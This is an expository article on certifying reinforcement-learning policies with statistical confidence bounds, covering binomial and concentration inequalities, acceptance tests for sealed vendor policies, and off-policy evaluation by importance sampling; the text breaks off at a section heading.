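# Performance certificates for reinforcement-learning policies under partial information

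## What a performance certificate says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. The result is a policy, which is a rule (possibly randomised) for choosing an action based on what the system has observed. Researchers have worked on policies that balance robots, set drug doses, pick advertisements and adjust the antennas of mobile networks. A performance certificate is a bound on the quality of such a policy, computed from data under stated assumptions, with a stated probability of being wrong.

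Most people who need a performance certificate must decide whether to accept a policy that someone else trained. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a telecom operator that buys control policies from several vendors. To protect their intellectual property, the vendors deliver a sealed program or a remote interface, so the operator can only send in observations and read off actions. Regulators want evidence that the network will stay safe. An average benchmark score doesn't help the operator or the regulators much, because it doesn't show how far off it could be.

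### Policy, episode, return and value

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) uses a small corridor as its example. An agent starts in the leftmost cell and must reach the rightmost one, five steps away. At each step it slips with probability p, and a slip ends the attempt. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal. The policy is "move right".

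An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its return is its total reward, here either 1 or 0. The value of the policy is its expected return. Here that is the chance of surviving five steps, (1 − p)⁵, where p is the chance of failing at each step. If p is 0.1, the value is about 0.59. A tester doesn't know p and has to infer the value from the ones and zeros returned by the episodes.

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses "return" for the expectation, which most authors call the value. Many authors give later rewards less weight and rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. These differences do not affect the logic of a certificate.

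### The definition, and what is random in it

Write π for the policy, V(π) for its value and D for the data, say the record of 100 test episodes. A certificate in its basic form is a number L, computed from D by a procedure chosen beforehand, such that

P( V(π) ≥ L(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

L is a lower confidence bound. The error probability δ is the largest allowed probability that the procedure issues a false bound. The confidence level is 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 means 95 per cent confidence.

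Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separates the fixed quantities from the random ones. The policy and its value are fixed, although the value is unknown. The data are random, because another 100 episodes would have gone differently, so L is random too. The probability in the formula is over repeated draws of the data.

In the corridor, suppose p really is 0.1. The tester uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula which at 100 episodes and δ = 0.05 amounts to subtracting about 0.12 from the observed success rate. A tester who sees 62 successes certifies a floor of about 0.50, and this is true. A tester who happens to see 72 successes certifies a floor of 0.598, and this is false, since the value is 0.590. Nothing in the second tester's paperwork would give the mistake away. The guarantee is only that draws like the second are rare, whatever p may be. (In this case they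 come up well under once in a hundred times, because Hoeffding's formula is cautious.)

Once a lower bound has been computed, the policy's value either exceeds it or doesn't, so the claim no longer involves a probability. Thomas gives the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95 per cent lower bound on a new policy's performance, and the researcher computes 0.8. The researcher should report that 0.8 is a 95 per cent confidence lower bound, not that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95.

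With δ = 0.05, a policy that falls short of the required value has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, but the chance that a certified policy falls short can be much higher. This difference matters when many policies go through the same test, though it may well change nothing for one policy tested once. Suppose developers submit 1,000 policies, of which only 20 meet the required value. If the test passes 80 per cent of the good policies and 5 per cent of the bad ones, it certifies 16 good policies and 49 bad ones. About three quarters of the certificates are then false, although each carries 95 per cent confidence.

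To give the executive the sentence she wanted, the researcher would have to start with a prior, a probability distribution over the policy's value before any data, and update it on the results. This gives a Bayesian credible bound, a number L for which P( V(π) ≥ L | D ) ≥ 1 − δ. Here the data are fixed and the value is uncertain. With a flat prior on the success rate, 62 successes in 100 give a 95 per cent credible floor of about 0.54. (Most of the gap between that and Hoeffding's 0.50 arises because Hoeffding's bound is conservative; an exact frequentist bound is about 0.53.) The credible bound is easier to interpret, but it depends on the prior. A flat prior would do badly with the 1,000 submissions, where a prior built from the developers' track record would lower the bound sharply. The frequentist certificate needs no prior and holds for every possible true value, but it describes the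 procedure and does not give the probability that this particular policy is good. Both kinds of bound can be checked for calibration by comparing the stated confidence with how often the bounds turn out to be true.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) call a policy "safe" if the data support the required performance floor at the required confidence. They add that the word describes our belief given the data rather than the policy itself. The same policy can therefore count as safe on a large data set but not on a small one.

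### Valid and useless

A valid bound can be uninformative. Dann and colleagues point out that an interval from the worst possible value to the best possible one always contains the true value, even with no data. Such bounds are usually called vacuous, and they are common in practice.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an extreme example of uninformative bounds. The paper uses 100,000 recorded episodes of a simplified mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, to compute lower bounds on the performance of a policy other than the one that generated the records. Returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the policy's estimated value was 0.191. Two standard inequalities gave 95 per cent lower bounds of −5,831,000 and −129,703, a third gave 0.055, and the paper's own gave 0.154. All four bounds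 are valid, but the first two add no information because the scaling already guaranteed a return of at least 0.

A small sample can also leave the lower bound at zero. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) simulate eight trials of a robot putting a peg in a hole, with a true success rate of 0.55. In this unlucky draw, only one trial succeeded, and the lower bound stayed at zero throughout all eight trials under every method they compared.

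### Claims a certificate can make

A floor on expected return is the commonest claim, though often it isn't the one the user needs.

The telecom operator would probably prefer an upper bound on the probability of failure. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the policy misses the client's goal or exceeds a safety budget. They include both conditions because a policy that ends every episode immediately would be safe but useless. The certificate is then an upper bound on the probability that an episode fails in either way.

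When a policy is already in use, the natural claim is that a new one improves on it. Thomas's motivating example is the treatment of a sometimes fatal disease. Doctors already follow some treatment policy, and they should replace it only if the data show with high confidence that the new one is at least as good. On a digital marketing problem, he obtained a 95 per cent confidence lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate, compared with an observed rate of 0.00432 for the existing policy. That observed rate is itself an estimate, so a strict claim of improvement needs either a known baseline or a bound on the difference between the two policies.

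Theorists more often bound the distance from the best policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) defines an algorithm as (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if after a specified number of episodes it outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. Dann and colleagues give such a bound, along with an interval for the policy's value, before each episode while the algorithm is still learning. These bounds are harder to establish because they require an upper bound on the value of the best policy, which nobody has found yet. They can also mislead an outsider. In the corridor with p = 0.1, "move right" is the best policy, so its distance from the best is zero, but it fails 41 per cent of the time.

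A certificate can also give a floor on the return of a single future episode, a number B that the next return will reach with some stated probability. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) gives one such floor, the expected return minus k times the variance of the return. The next return exceeds this floor with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is a positive constant. A larger k raises the probability but lowers the floor. The expectation and variance are unknown in practice, so a certificate computed from data has to allow for error in both. It therefore includes two probabilities, one for the data already collected and one for the episode to come.

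Schnitzer and colleagues use the same nested structure but also let the task vary, so that each corridor has its own p. They certify that a new corridor will give the policy a value of at least B with probability at least 1 − ε. That statement holds with confidence 1 − δ over the sampled corridors and the episodes run in them. Their illustration uses 250 corridors, 1,000 episodes in each, and 99 per cent confidence. The 99 per cent is 1 − δ, not the probability that the policy will achieve at least B in the next corridor.

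### A good average with a bad tail

A delivery robot that scores 90 for a completed run and −200 for a collision, and collides in 2 per cent of its runs, has a value (expected return) of 0.98 × 90 − 0.02 × 200 = 84.2. A slower robot that scores 80 on every run has a lower value, 80. If 10,000 test runs of the first robot average 84.2, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent lower confidence bound above 80 on its value. This certificate is correct, but the robot still collides in one run in fifty, and further testing would raise the bound without making collisions less frequent.

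A ceiling on failure probability exposes the problem immediately, but a single-episode floor does so only if it is set at a high enough probability. At 95 per cent the robot's floor is 90, because 98 runs in 100 score that much, and at 99 per cent it is −200. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction of episodes, changes less abruptly with the chosen level. Over the worst 5 per cent of runs, this robot averages −26. Dann and colleagues mention this measure as something users in high-stakes settings might want certified. Their own certificates cover only the expectation, and they note that a single episode's total generally cannot be predicted accurately because the environment is random.

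### Ways in which information is partial

Some gaps in the evidence loosen a certificate without making it false. The obvious example is having few test episodes, which is the usual gap in robotics because each trial takes time and money. Records that show outcomes only for the actions taken can have the same effect. If the old policy never tried an action, the records contain no information about its outcome. Thomas proves that the standard estimate then errs on the low side if returns cannot be negative, so the floor is lower but still holds.

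The operator in *CORE-RL* has no access to the policy's internals, and so cannot analyse the network's weights or use the policy's action probabilities to reweight old records. The operator can still run tests, and the lack of access does not weaken a certificate based on those tests.

Performance is harder to certify when part of the state is hidden. Thomas gives the example of a four-by-four grid in which an episode stops after 100 steps and the policy sees its position but no clock. One square gives a small reward for as long as the agent stays there, and the exit gives a large one. An agent with a clock would do best to wait on that square and leave just in time, but without a clock the best policy has to leave at random. An analyst who treats position as the whole state introduces an error that the stated δ doesn't cover, so Thomas derives his guarantees for the partially observed case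 from the start.

The remaining gaps are the dangerous ones, because they can make a bound tight and false.

An unmeasured confounder is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the logged decision and its outcome. Suppose doctors give a strong drug to patients who look frail, but the charts don't record frailty. The weak drug will be associated with good outcomes partly because sturdier patients received it. A lower bound computed from these charts for the policy of giving everyone the weak drug will be too high, and adding more charts will reduce the statistical uncertainty without removing this bias.

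Rewards may be inferred or borrowed. A vendor may have trained on a reward that omits some of the client's performance indicators, so GS and colleagues evaluate with the client's own reward. In its simulations, *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) measures the mismatch directly, as the policy's value under the proxy reward minus its value under the intended reward. A certificate on the proxy value carries over to the intended reward only if someone can bound that difference.

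Finally, the test environment may differ from the real one. Simulators lack some of the sensor noise and friction of real equipment, and real conditions also change after the test. Thomas gives the examples of a robot that wears out and bacteria that become resistant to a treatment that looks excellent in the old records.

### What to write down before looking at the data

Most ways to misread or abuse a certificate depend on leaving something undecided until the results are in. Filling in a short form beforehand prevents them. The example below is for a hospital that wants to use the delivery robot.

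| Line | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Build 4.2, with all settings frozen before testing |
| Quantity | Probability that a run fails, meaning no delivery within 20 minutes or any collision |
| Population of situations | Ground-floor deliveries between 7 am and 7 pm, routes drawn at random from the order log |
| Error probability | δ = 0.05, from 1,000 runs, with one analysis at the end |
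| Acceptance threshold | Upper bound on the failure probability of at most 0.01 |
| Assumptions | Runs are independent; the floor plan, traffic and sensors stay as they were during the test |
| If the bound falls short | No deployment; any retest uses a new build and new runs |

The policy version comes first because the simple guarantees hold for a policy chosen without using the test data. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) fixes the policy and solver settings, then draws the test episodes independently of training and model selection. When the same data are used to learn and evaluate a policy, the learned policy depends on the data used to evaluate it. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this dependence makes the theorem for evaluating a fixed policy inapplicable to the learned one.

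The population line specifies the robot's operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is intended and claimed to work. Night deliveries are outside this domain, so the certificate does not apply to them.

GS and colleagues distinguish the error probability from the acceptance threshold, two quantities that people often confuse. The error probability (one minus the confidence) concerns the statistical uncertainty of a finite test, while the threshold is how much risk the user will tolerate in service. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent does not make a 1 per cent failure rate acceptable. With the entries above, the hospital can calculate in advance that it will accept the robot if at most four of the 1,000 runs fail. It will almost certainly reject a robot whose true collision rate is 2 per cent.

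The last line takes the most discipline to follow. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" when the bound falls below the required floor, and the existing policy stays in place. This doesn't show that the new policy is bad, since a good policy with too few test runs will also fall short. The tester may then be tempted to run a few more episodes and check again, but Chen and Weng warn that this invalidates methods built for a fixed sample size. A tester who keeps adding runs until the bound clears the threshold has more than one chance to be wrong, so the δ on the form no longer limits the test's probability of error.

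## Certifying a policy by running it

The most direct way to certify a policy is to run it many times in the conditions where it will be deployed. The tester doesn't need a model of the environment. The policy must not change during testing, because runs of one version provide no evidence about the next.

The tester decides what counts as a failed episode, draws episodes independently from the situations the certificate will cover, counts the failures, and converts the count into an upper bound on the failure probability.

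When a task has no natural end, the tester sees only the beginning of each episode. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require a score that further observation can never lower. "Reached the goal" meets this condition, and counting a run as a failure when the tester cuts it off before the robot arrives can only make the certificate more cautious. "Never collided" does not, because the robot may hit something after the cut-off, so a certificate about collisions has to name a time limit.

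### When no run fails

Suppose the policy fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the others. It gets through N episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out every p that would have made such a clean record less likely than δ. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^N = δ, so the bound is

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

If the true p is larger than this, a clean record has probability below δ, so the tester issues a false bound of this kind with probability at most δ.

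Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a policy's failure rate is at most 5 per cent takes 59 episodes without a failure. A limit of 1 per cent takes 299, and 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. After N episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The number of episodes needed grows in inverse proportion to the limit, so very small failure rates are hard to establish by testing alone.

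Actual test programmes are often smaller than this. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that roboticists commonly evaluate a policy with fewer than 50 runs. They study policies trained to imitate human demonstrations, but the same statistics apply however a policy was trained. Even after 50 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 5.8 per cent.

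### When some runs fail

The same reasoning works for k failures in N episodes. The tester now looks for the p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

The solution is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. Software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. When k = 0, only one term of the sum remains, and the bound reduces to the zero-failure formula.

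Each failure makes the test longer. At 95 per cent confidence and a 5 per cent limit, a policy that fails once needs 93 episodes instead of 59, and one that fails three times needs 153. For 90 per cent confidence, GS and colleagues list requirements from 45 episodes with no failures, through 538 with 20, to 2,275 with 100. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4 per cent, and it takes thousands of episodes to distinguish a policy that close to the limit from one just over it.

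Clopper–Pearson assumes that the episodes are independent, each has the same failure probability, and the tester fixed N in advance. It needs no assumption about the policy or the physics, and its error probability never exceeds δ at any sample size. The textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error) does not have this guarantee. After 59 runs without a failure, its standard error is zero, so its upper limit on the failure probability is also zero. GS and colleagues reject it as unsafe because its coverage is worst for probabilities near zero and one, where reliability claims usually lie.

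Small samples also make comparisons weaker than they look. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares, as an example, two policies on a pancake task. The first succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and the second in 11 of 17. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior still gives an 11 per cent probability that the second policy is better. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the first policy's success rate is about 62 per cent, well below the observed 83 per cent.

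Clopper–Pearson is slightly loose because failures come in whole numbers, so the actual error probability is usually somewhat below δ. Vincent and colleagues remove this looseness by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The resulting bound has exactly the stated error probability and is as tight as any valid bound can be. After ten successes in ten runs, Clopper–Pearson gives a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.74 on the success rate. The randomised bound starts at 0.74 and rises with the random number, and in one draw out of 20 it equals 1, which would certify from ten runs that the policy never fails. This is mathematically legitimate, but it would be difficult to defend to a regulator, and two laboratories with identical results would report different bounds.

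### Bounds for returns

A return can take many values, so a count of failures is not enough to bound its average. Hoeffding's inequality handles any return that lies between known limits a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the policy is at least

observed mean − (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

The subtracted penalty depends on the width of the range of possible returns, not on how much the returns actually vary, so a policy that scores almost the same every time gets the same penalty as an erratic one.

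Bennett's inequality improves on this by using the variance of the returns, but nobody knows the true variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a version that uses the variance V observed in the sample. For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the floor is

observed mean − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / N ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)).

The square-root term is smaller when the data are less spread out. The last term accounts for having to estimate the variance, and it falls quickly as N grows.

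The faster delivery robot's returns in the earlier example span 290 points, but 98 per cent of them are identical. After its 10,000 test runs, Hoeffding's penalty is 3.5 points and the empirical Bernstein penalty is 1.4, so the floors are 80.7 and 82.8. After only 100 runs, both penalties are about 36 points and neither floor is much use. Empirical Bernstein is the better choice when the sample is large and the returns vary little compared with their possible range. When the returns are split evenly between the two extremes, Hoeffding always gives the tighter floor.

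All three methods apply to pass/fail outcomes, since a failure rate is an average of zeros and ones. The number of failure-free episodes that each one needs at 95 per cent confidence differs enormously:

| Method | 5% failure limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 174 | 862 | 8,609 |
| Hoeffding | 600 | 14,979 | about 1.5 million |

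For returns, the main assumption to check is the range, which has to come from the reward's definition or the physics of the task because later returns can fall outside the range seen in the sample. The episodes also have to be independent, though they need not be identically distributed, as Maurer and Pontil show for their bound. If conditions change during the test, however, the floor applies only to the average over the conditions tested.

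If a tester cuts off a long task early and later rewards can be negative, the measured return may be too high. Schnitzer and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the largest loss that could still follow. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a worst reward of −1, the subtraction is about 0.65 for a run cut off after 500 steps.

### Several bounds at once

A certificate often contains several bounds, such as one for each level of sensor noise. If nine bounds each have a 5 per cent error probability, the probability that at least one is false could be as high as 45 per cent. To apply the Bonferroni correction, the tester divides δ by the number of bounds and computes each bound at that stricter level. The correction relies on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. This rule holds whether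 or not the events are independent, so the tester can use the same episodes for all the bounds.

Certifying all the configurations together requires moderately more episodes. With nine configurations and 90 per cent overall confidence, each bound gets an error probability of 1.1 per cent. Showing that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent then takes 88 failure-free episodes per configuration, instead of the 45 needed for a single configuration.

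*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses the same method to compare policies. It runs each candidate on the same fresh scenarios as a reference policy that has access to the full state. Scenarios where both succeed or both fail cancel out. The others count as gains if only the candidate succeeds and losses if only the reference does, and Clopper–Pearson gives bounds on the probability of each. A candidate passes if it is at most five percentage points worse than the reference, at 95 per cent confidence over all candidates together. With a single candidate, 200 scenarios, four gains and four losses, the lower bound on the difference would be about −4.5 points, so the candidate would narrowly pass.

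### An acceptance test for sealed policies

In October 2026, GS and colleagues combined these tools into their acceptance test for sealed vendor policies. The experiments use three simulated robots from a public safety benchmark: a four-legged "ant", a car and a simple point-shaped vehicle. For each robot, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that maximise reward, and their "Lagrangian" variants also penalise safety costs during training.

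The combined measure of task and safety failures used a safety budget of 100. Every policy ran for 10,000 episodes in each configuration, and a configuration passed if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5 per cent. The confidence level was 90 per cent, with a Bonferroni correction over the configurations in each grid.

Without added noise, only two of the 12 policies passed. Both came from TRPO-Lagrangian, with bounds of 1.04 per cent on the ant and 3.28 per cent on the point vehicle. A test of task completion alone would have passed most of the others. PPO on the car completed its task in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5 per cent of them. A test of safety alone would have shown PPO on the ant improving greatly with 5 per cent sensor noise, because the share of episodes that exceeded the safety budget fell from 98 per cent to zero. But with that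 noise, the policy failed its task 86 per cent of the time.

The basic noise grid combined three levels of action noise with three levels of sensor noise, giving nine configurations. It was run separately with Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a bounded adversarial disturbance. Tests on the car also changed mass and friction, randomised the dynamics, delayed the actions and rearranged the layout, in grids of nine to 15 configurations. The configurations that pass make up the policy's certified operational design domain. For TRPO-Lagrangian on the point vehicle, this domain includes Gaussian action noise of up to 10 per cent but no Gaussian sensor noise, because 5 per cent sensor noise raises the failure rate from 2.9 to 38.9 per cent. The same policy passed all nine adversarial configurations, with failure rates of about 3 per cent. An adversary should do more damage than random noise of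 similar size, so the two noise scales are probably not comparable.

#### A verdict that depends on the correction

TRPO-Lagrangian on the car failed its task in 1.64 per cent of noise-free episodes and exceeded the safety budget in 3.00 per cent. Either rate alone would pass, but together they give 460 failures in 10,000 episodes, or 4.60 per cent.

For 460 failures in 10,000 episodes, the ordinary 90 per cent Clopper–Pearson bound is about 4.9 per cent, and the policy passes. Dividing the error probability by nine raises the bound to 5.10 per cent, and the policy fails. The same episodes appear in the grids with 12 and 15 configurations, where the bounds are 5.13 and 5.14 per cent.

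Which bound is right depends on the claim that the operator fixed beforehand. If the only question was whether the policy works without noise, the uncorrected bound is valid. An operator who will pick out whichever configurations pass needs the correction, because each configuration is another chance for a bad policy to get lucky. (A rule of "accept only if all nine pass" would not need it. A false acceptance would then require some particular bad configuration to pass, and that has a probability of at most δ.)

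Results this close to the limit are also easy to over-interpret. The car policy failed without noise but passed with 5 per cent Gaussian action noise, where it had 444 failures. Chance alone moves such a count by about 21 either way, so the pass is not evidence that the noise helped. Among the other car results, a configuration with 449 failures passes and one with 451 does not.

#### A floor with nothing standing on it

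PPO on the point vehicle had a mean reward of 26.45 under 5 per cent action noise. Subtracting the Hoeffding penalty of almost exactly 300 points gives a floor of −273.54.

Under Hoeffding's formula, the penalty of 300 implies a reward range of 20,000. With nine configurations sharing an error probability of 0.1, ln(1/δ) is ln 90, or about 4.5. The square root of 4.5/20,000 is 0.015, and 300 divided by 0.015 is 20,000. The penalty of 309.4 for the grids with 12 configurations gives the same range.

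A range of 20,000 is extremely wide for a task on which good policies score in the twenties. The floor is the mean minus 300 for every policy. In the published comparison for the point vehicle, all the floors lie between about −273 and −299, even for a policy that fails in 79 per cent of its episodes. The bound is valid but too loose to inform any decision about this robot. Reducing the 300-point penalty to one point would take about 900 million episodes per configuration. The same penalty matters little for the ant, where TRPO-Lagrangian averages 2,863 and has a floor of 2,563.

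A justified range of 100 would have cut the penalty to 1.5 points. The empirical Bernstein bound would have helped even with a range of 20,000. Its last term is about 24 points, so if the returns had a standard deviation of, say, 10, the floor would have been close to 2.

#### How far the results reach

GS and colleagues trained each policy from a single random seed. This does not weaken the certificate for each frozen policy, but the results are poor evidence about the algorithms, since another run of TRPO-Lagrangian might have produced a worse policy. They ran all the tests in simulation, so the certificates hold for the simulator and apply to real equipment only as far as the simulator matches it.

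The correction applies to one policy and one grid at a time, so someone who relies on the Gaussian, uniform and adversarial grids together has an overall error probability of up to 30 per cent. The bounds hold only at the tested noise levels, and the areas between those levels on a map of the operational design domain are interpolated.

### How the guarantee fails

All of these bounds assume that no episode influences another. For the binomial bound, Vincent and colleagues add that conditions must not shift between runs, and give the example of light changing at sunset. A simulator makes these assumptions easy to meet, because the tester can reset it and draw fresh noise for every run. On a physical robot, gripper wear and battery drain carry over from one run to the next.

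Repeating a few situations many times causes a less obvious kind of dependence. Suppose the hospital tests its robot on ten randomly chosen routes, 100 times each, and sees no failures. If all 1,000 runs were independent draws, the 95 per cent ceiling on the failure rate would be 0.3 per cent. But if success depends entirely on the route, the hospital has only ten observations, and the ceiling on the share of bad routes is 26 per cent. Running a route more often improves the estimate for that route, but reducing the uncertainty about new routes requires testing more of them. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore treat these two kinds of uncertainty separately.

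GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This is safe only if the tester uses the early checks to give up on a policy, and never to accept one. Suppose the tester uses their sample sizes for 90 per cent confidence, checking after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes and accepting the policy at the first check where the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate is below 5 per cent. A policy that really fails 5 per cent of the time then passes with a probability of about 20 per cent, twice the stated error. Some other bounds remain valid however often the tester checks.

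The published results for the car policy include two more batches of 10,000 episodes under settings that amount to no disturbance, with 481 and 459 failures. Pooling all three batches gives 1,400 failures in 30,000 episodes and a corrected bound of 4.95 per cent, which passes. This would be a good certificate if the plan had called for 30,000 episodes from the start, but pooling the batches after seeing the first one fail gives the policy another attempt.

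The definition of failure can change the verdict just as easily. Under the adversarial disturbance, the car policy's bounds average 5.15 per cent with a safety budget of 100. The average falls to 2.3 per cent with a budget of 250 and rises to 46 per cent with a budget of 25. Each budget might suit some client, but someone who chose the budget after the test could get almost any answer. Excluding inconvenient runs can also change the verdict. In the hospital's test, five failures in 1,000 runs give a bound of 1.05 per cent, just over the 1 per cent limit. If someone decides afterwards that one collision was the cleaner's fault, four failures remain, the bound drops to 0.91 per cent, and the robot passes.

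## Certifying a policy from another policy's records

A hospital will not try an unproven treatment rule on 300 patients just to collect test episodes, but it has records of patients treated under the current rule. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's value from records of another policy's decisions. The policy to be certified is the target policy, and the one that made the recorded decisions is the logging policy. The estimation is difficult because each record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

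### Reweighting the records

Suppose a clinic logged 1,000 decisions between treatments A and B. For each patient, it chose B at random with probability 0.1 and A otherwise. B succeeded for 70 of the 100 patients who received it, and A for 450 of 900. The clinic wants to certify the policy "always B".

The importance weight of a record is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's probability of it. Records of patients who received B have a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and records of patients who received A have a weight of 0. The importance-sampling estimate multiplies each outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) by its weight and averages over all the records. In this example, the estimate is 70 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.70.

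This procedure gives the right answer on average. Write x for what the clinic recorded about a patient before treatment, r(x, a) for the mean reward of action a for such a patient, and π_b for the logging policy. The expected weighted reward is

Σ π_b(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π_b(a|x)] × r(x, a) = Σ π(a|x) r(x, a), summing over the actions a.

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the reward the target policy would earn on this patient. Averaging over patients gives V(π), so the estimate is unbiased.

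The cancellation requires the true logging probabilities. If the analyst wrongly believes that the draw picked B with probability 0.08, the weights become 12.5 and the estimate becomes 0.875. An advertising system can store the probability with each decision, but doctors don't choose treatments at random, so an analyst of medical records usually has to estimate it.

It also requires overlap, which means the logging policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take. If the logging policy never takes one of those actions, that action's reward drops out of the sum. A lower bound still holds in that case if rewards cannot be negative, but an upper bound does not. With negative rewards the estimate can be too high, so analysts rescale returns to make the worst possible one zero. Steier points out that evaluation can succeed on records too narrow for finding the best policy,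 because the records need to represent only what the target policy would do.

### From an estimate of 0.70 to a floor

The weighted rewards in the clinic's records are either 0 or 10, so the range in Hoeffding's inequality is 10 instead of 1. The penalty is therefore 0.387, which gives a 95 per cent floor of about 0.31. The empirical Bernstein bound gives a floor of 0.395. If the clinic had given B to all 1,000 patients and seen 700 successes, Hoeffding's floor would have been 0.66.

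Little of this loss comes from having only 100 patients on B. Those patients are a random sample, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for 70 successes in 100 is about 0.62. The rest of the loss comes from the estimator and the inequality applied to it.

*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) shows that the mean squared error of the importance-sampling estimator is exactly (V₁ + V₂)/n, where V₁ reflects the randomness of the outcomes and V₂ reflects the randomness of the logging policy's choice of actions. For "always B", with a true success rate of 0.7, V₁ is 2.1 and V₂ is 4.41. The standard error is therefore 0.081, compared with 0.046 for the plain success rate among the B patients. If the logging policy had happened to choose B 120 times, with 84 successes, the plain success rate would still be 0.70, but the importance-sampling estimate would be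 0.84.

Because the weighted rewards take only two values here, an analyst can also apply the binomial bound to 70 successes in 1,000 and multiply the result by ten. This gives 0.57, so most of the gap between 0.395 and 0.62 comes from the general-purpose inequality, and the remaining 0.05 comes from the estimator.

The plain success rate works well here because there are only two treatments and the policy ignores the patient's characteristics. If the policy chose among 25 treatments according to age and blood pressure, the analyst would need a success rate for every combination of treatment, age and blood pressure, and many combinations would have few records or none. Li and colleagues prove that the error of the plain averages can exceed the best achievable error by a factor that grows with the number of actions. Importance sampling does not require grouping the records this way, so it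 remains the usual starting point.

#### A tighter floor by betting

*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reduces how much the inequality lowers the certified floor. For each candidate value ν, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fraction b of her current money on every record. A record with weighted reward Y multiplies her money by 1 − b + bY/ν. If the policy's value is ν, then Y/ν averages 1 and the game is fair. Ville's inequality states that a gambler in a fair game ever reaches 1/δ units with probability at most δ. At 95 per cent confidence, the analyst can therefore rule out every ν for which the gambler ends with more than 20 units. The floor is the smallest ν left.

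Any rule for choosing b gives a valid floor, but a poor rule makes it loose. Ryu and colleagues average the gambler's money over all constant values of b, so the user has nothing to tune and needs no upper limit on the weights. On the clinic's records, their method guarantees a floor of at least 0.44. They present it for single decisions, but the argument requires only that the weighted returns be independent and nonnegative.

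Empirical Bernstein bounds are still used. *SNPL* (2025) combines them with importance weights to bound a new policy's advantage over a baseline on several objectives at once. The paper notes that the resulting bounds may be conservative in practice and also offers approximate ones.

### Whole episodes

In an episode with many decisions, the weight is the probability of the whole episode under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Each probability is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment responds in the same way whichever policy chose the action, so its factors cancel, leaving

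w = product over all steps t of π(aₜ|xₜ) / π_b(aₜ|xₜ).

The analyst can compute this without a model of the patient or the robot, but the ratios multiply. If the clinic's policy covered five visits and chose B with probability 0.1 at each, only one episode in 100,000 would match "always B", and its weight would be 100,000.

Smaller differences between the policies also add up. Suppose the logging policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions at each step. The table shows the average squared weight for three target policies, which is roughly the number of logged episodes needed to provide as much information as one run of the target policy.

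| Target policy | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action 60% of the time | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| First action 90% of the time | 1.64 | 11.9 | about 19,800 |
| First action always | 2 | 32 | about 1.05 million |

The growth is exponential in every row, but the rate depends on how far the target policy departs from the logging policy. Records of 20-step episodes can be enough to certify a small change to the current policy, but a large change may need more episodes than anyone will collect.

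Per-decision importance sampling slows the growth when rewards arrive throughout the episode. It multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t, because later actions cannot have affected it. If the only reward comes at the end, as when a patient survives or dies, it gives the same estimate as ordinary importance sampling.

### Truncating the largest returns

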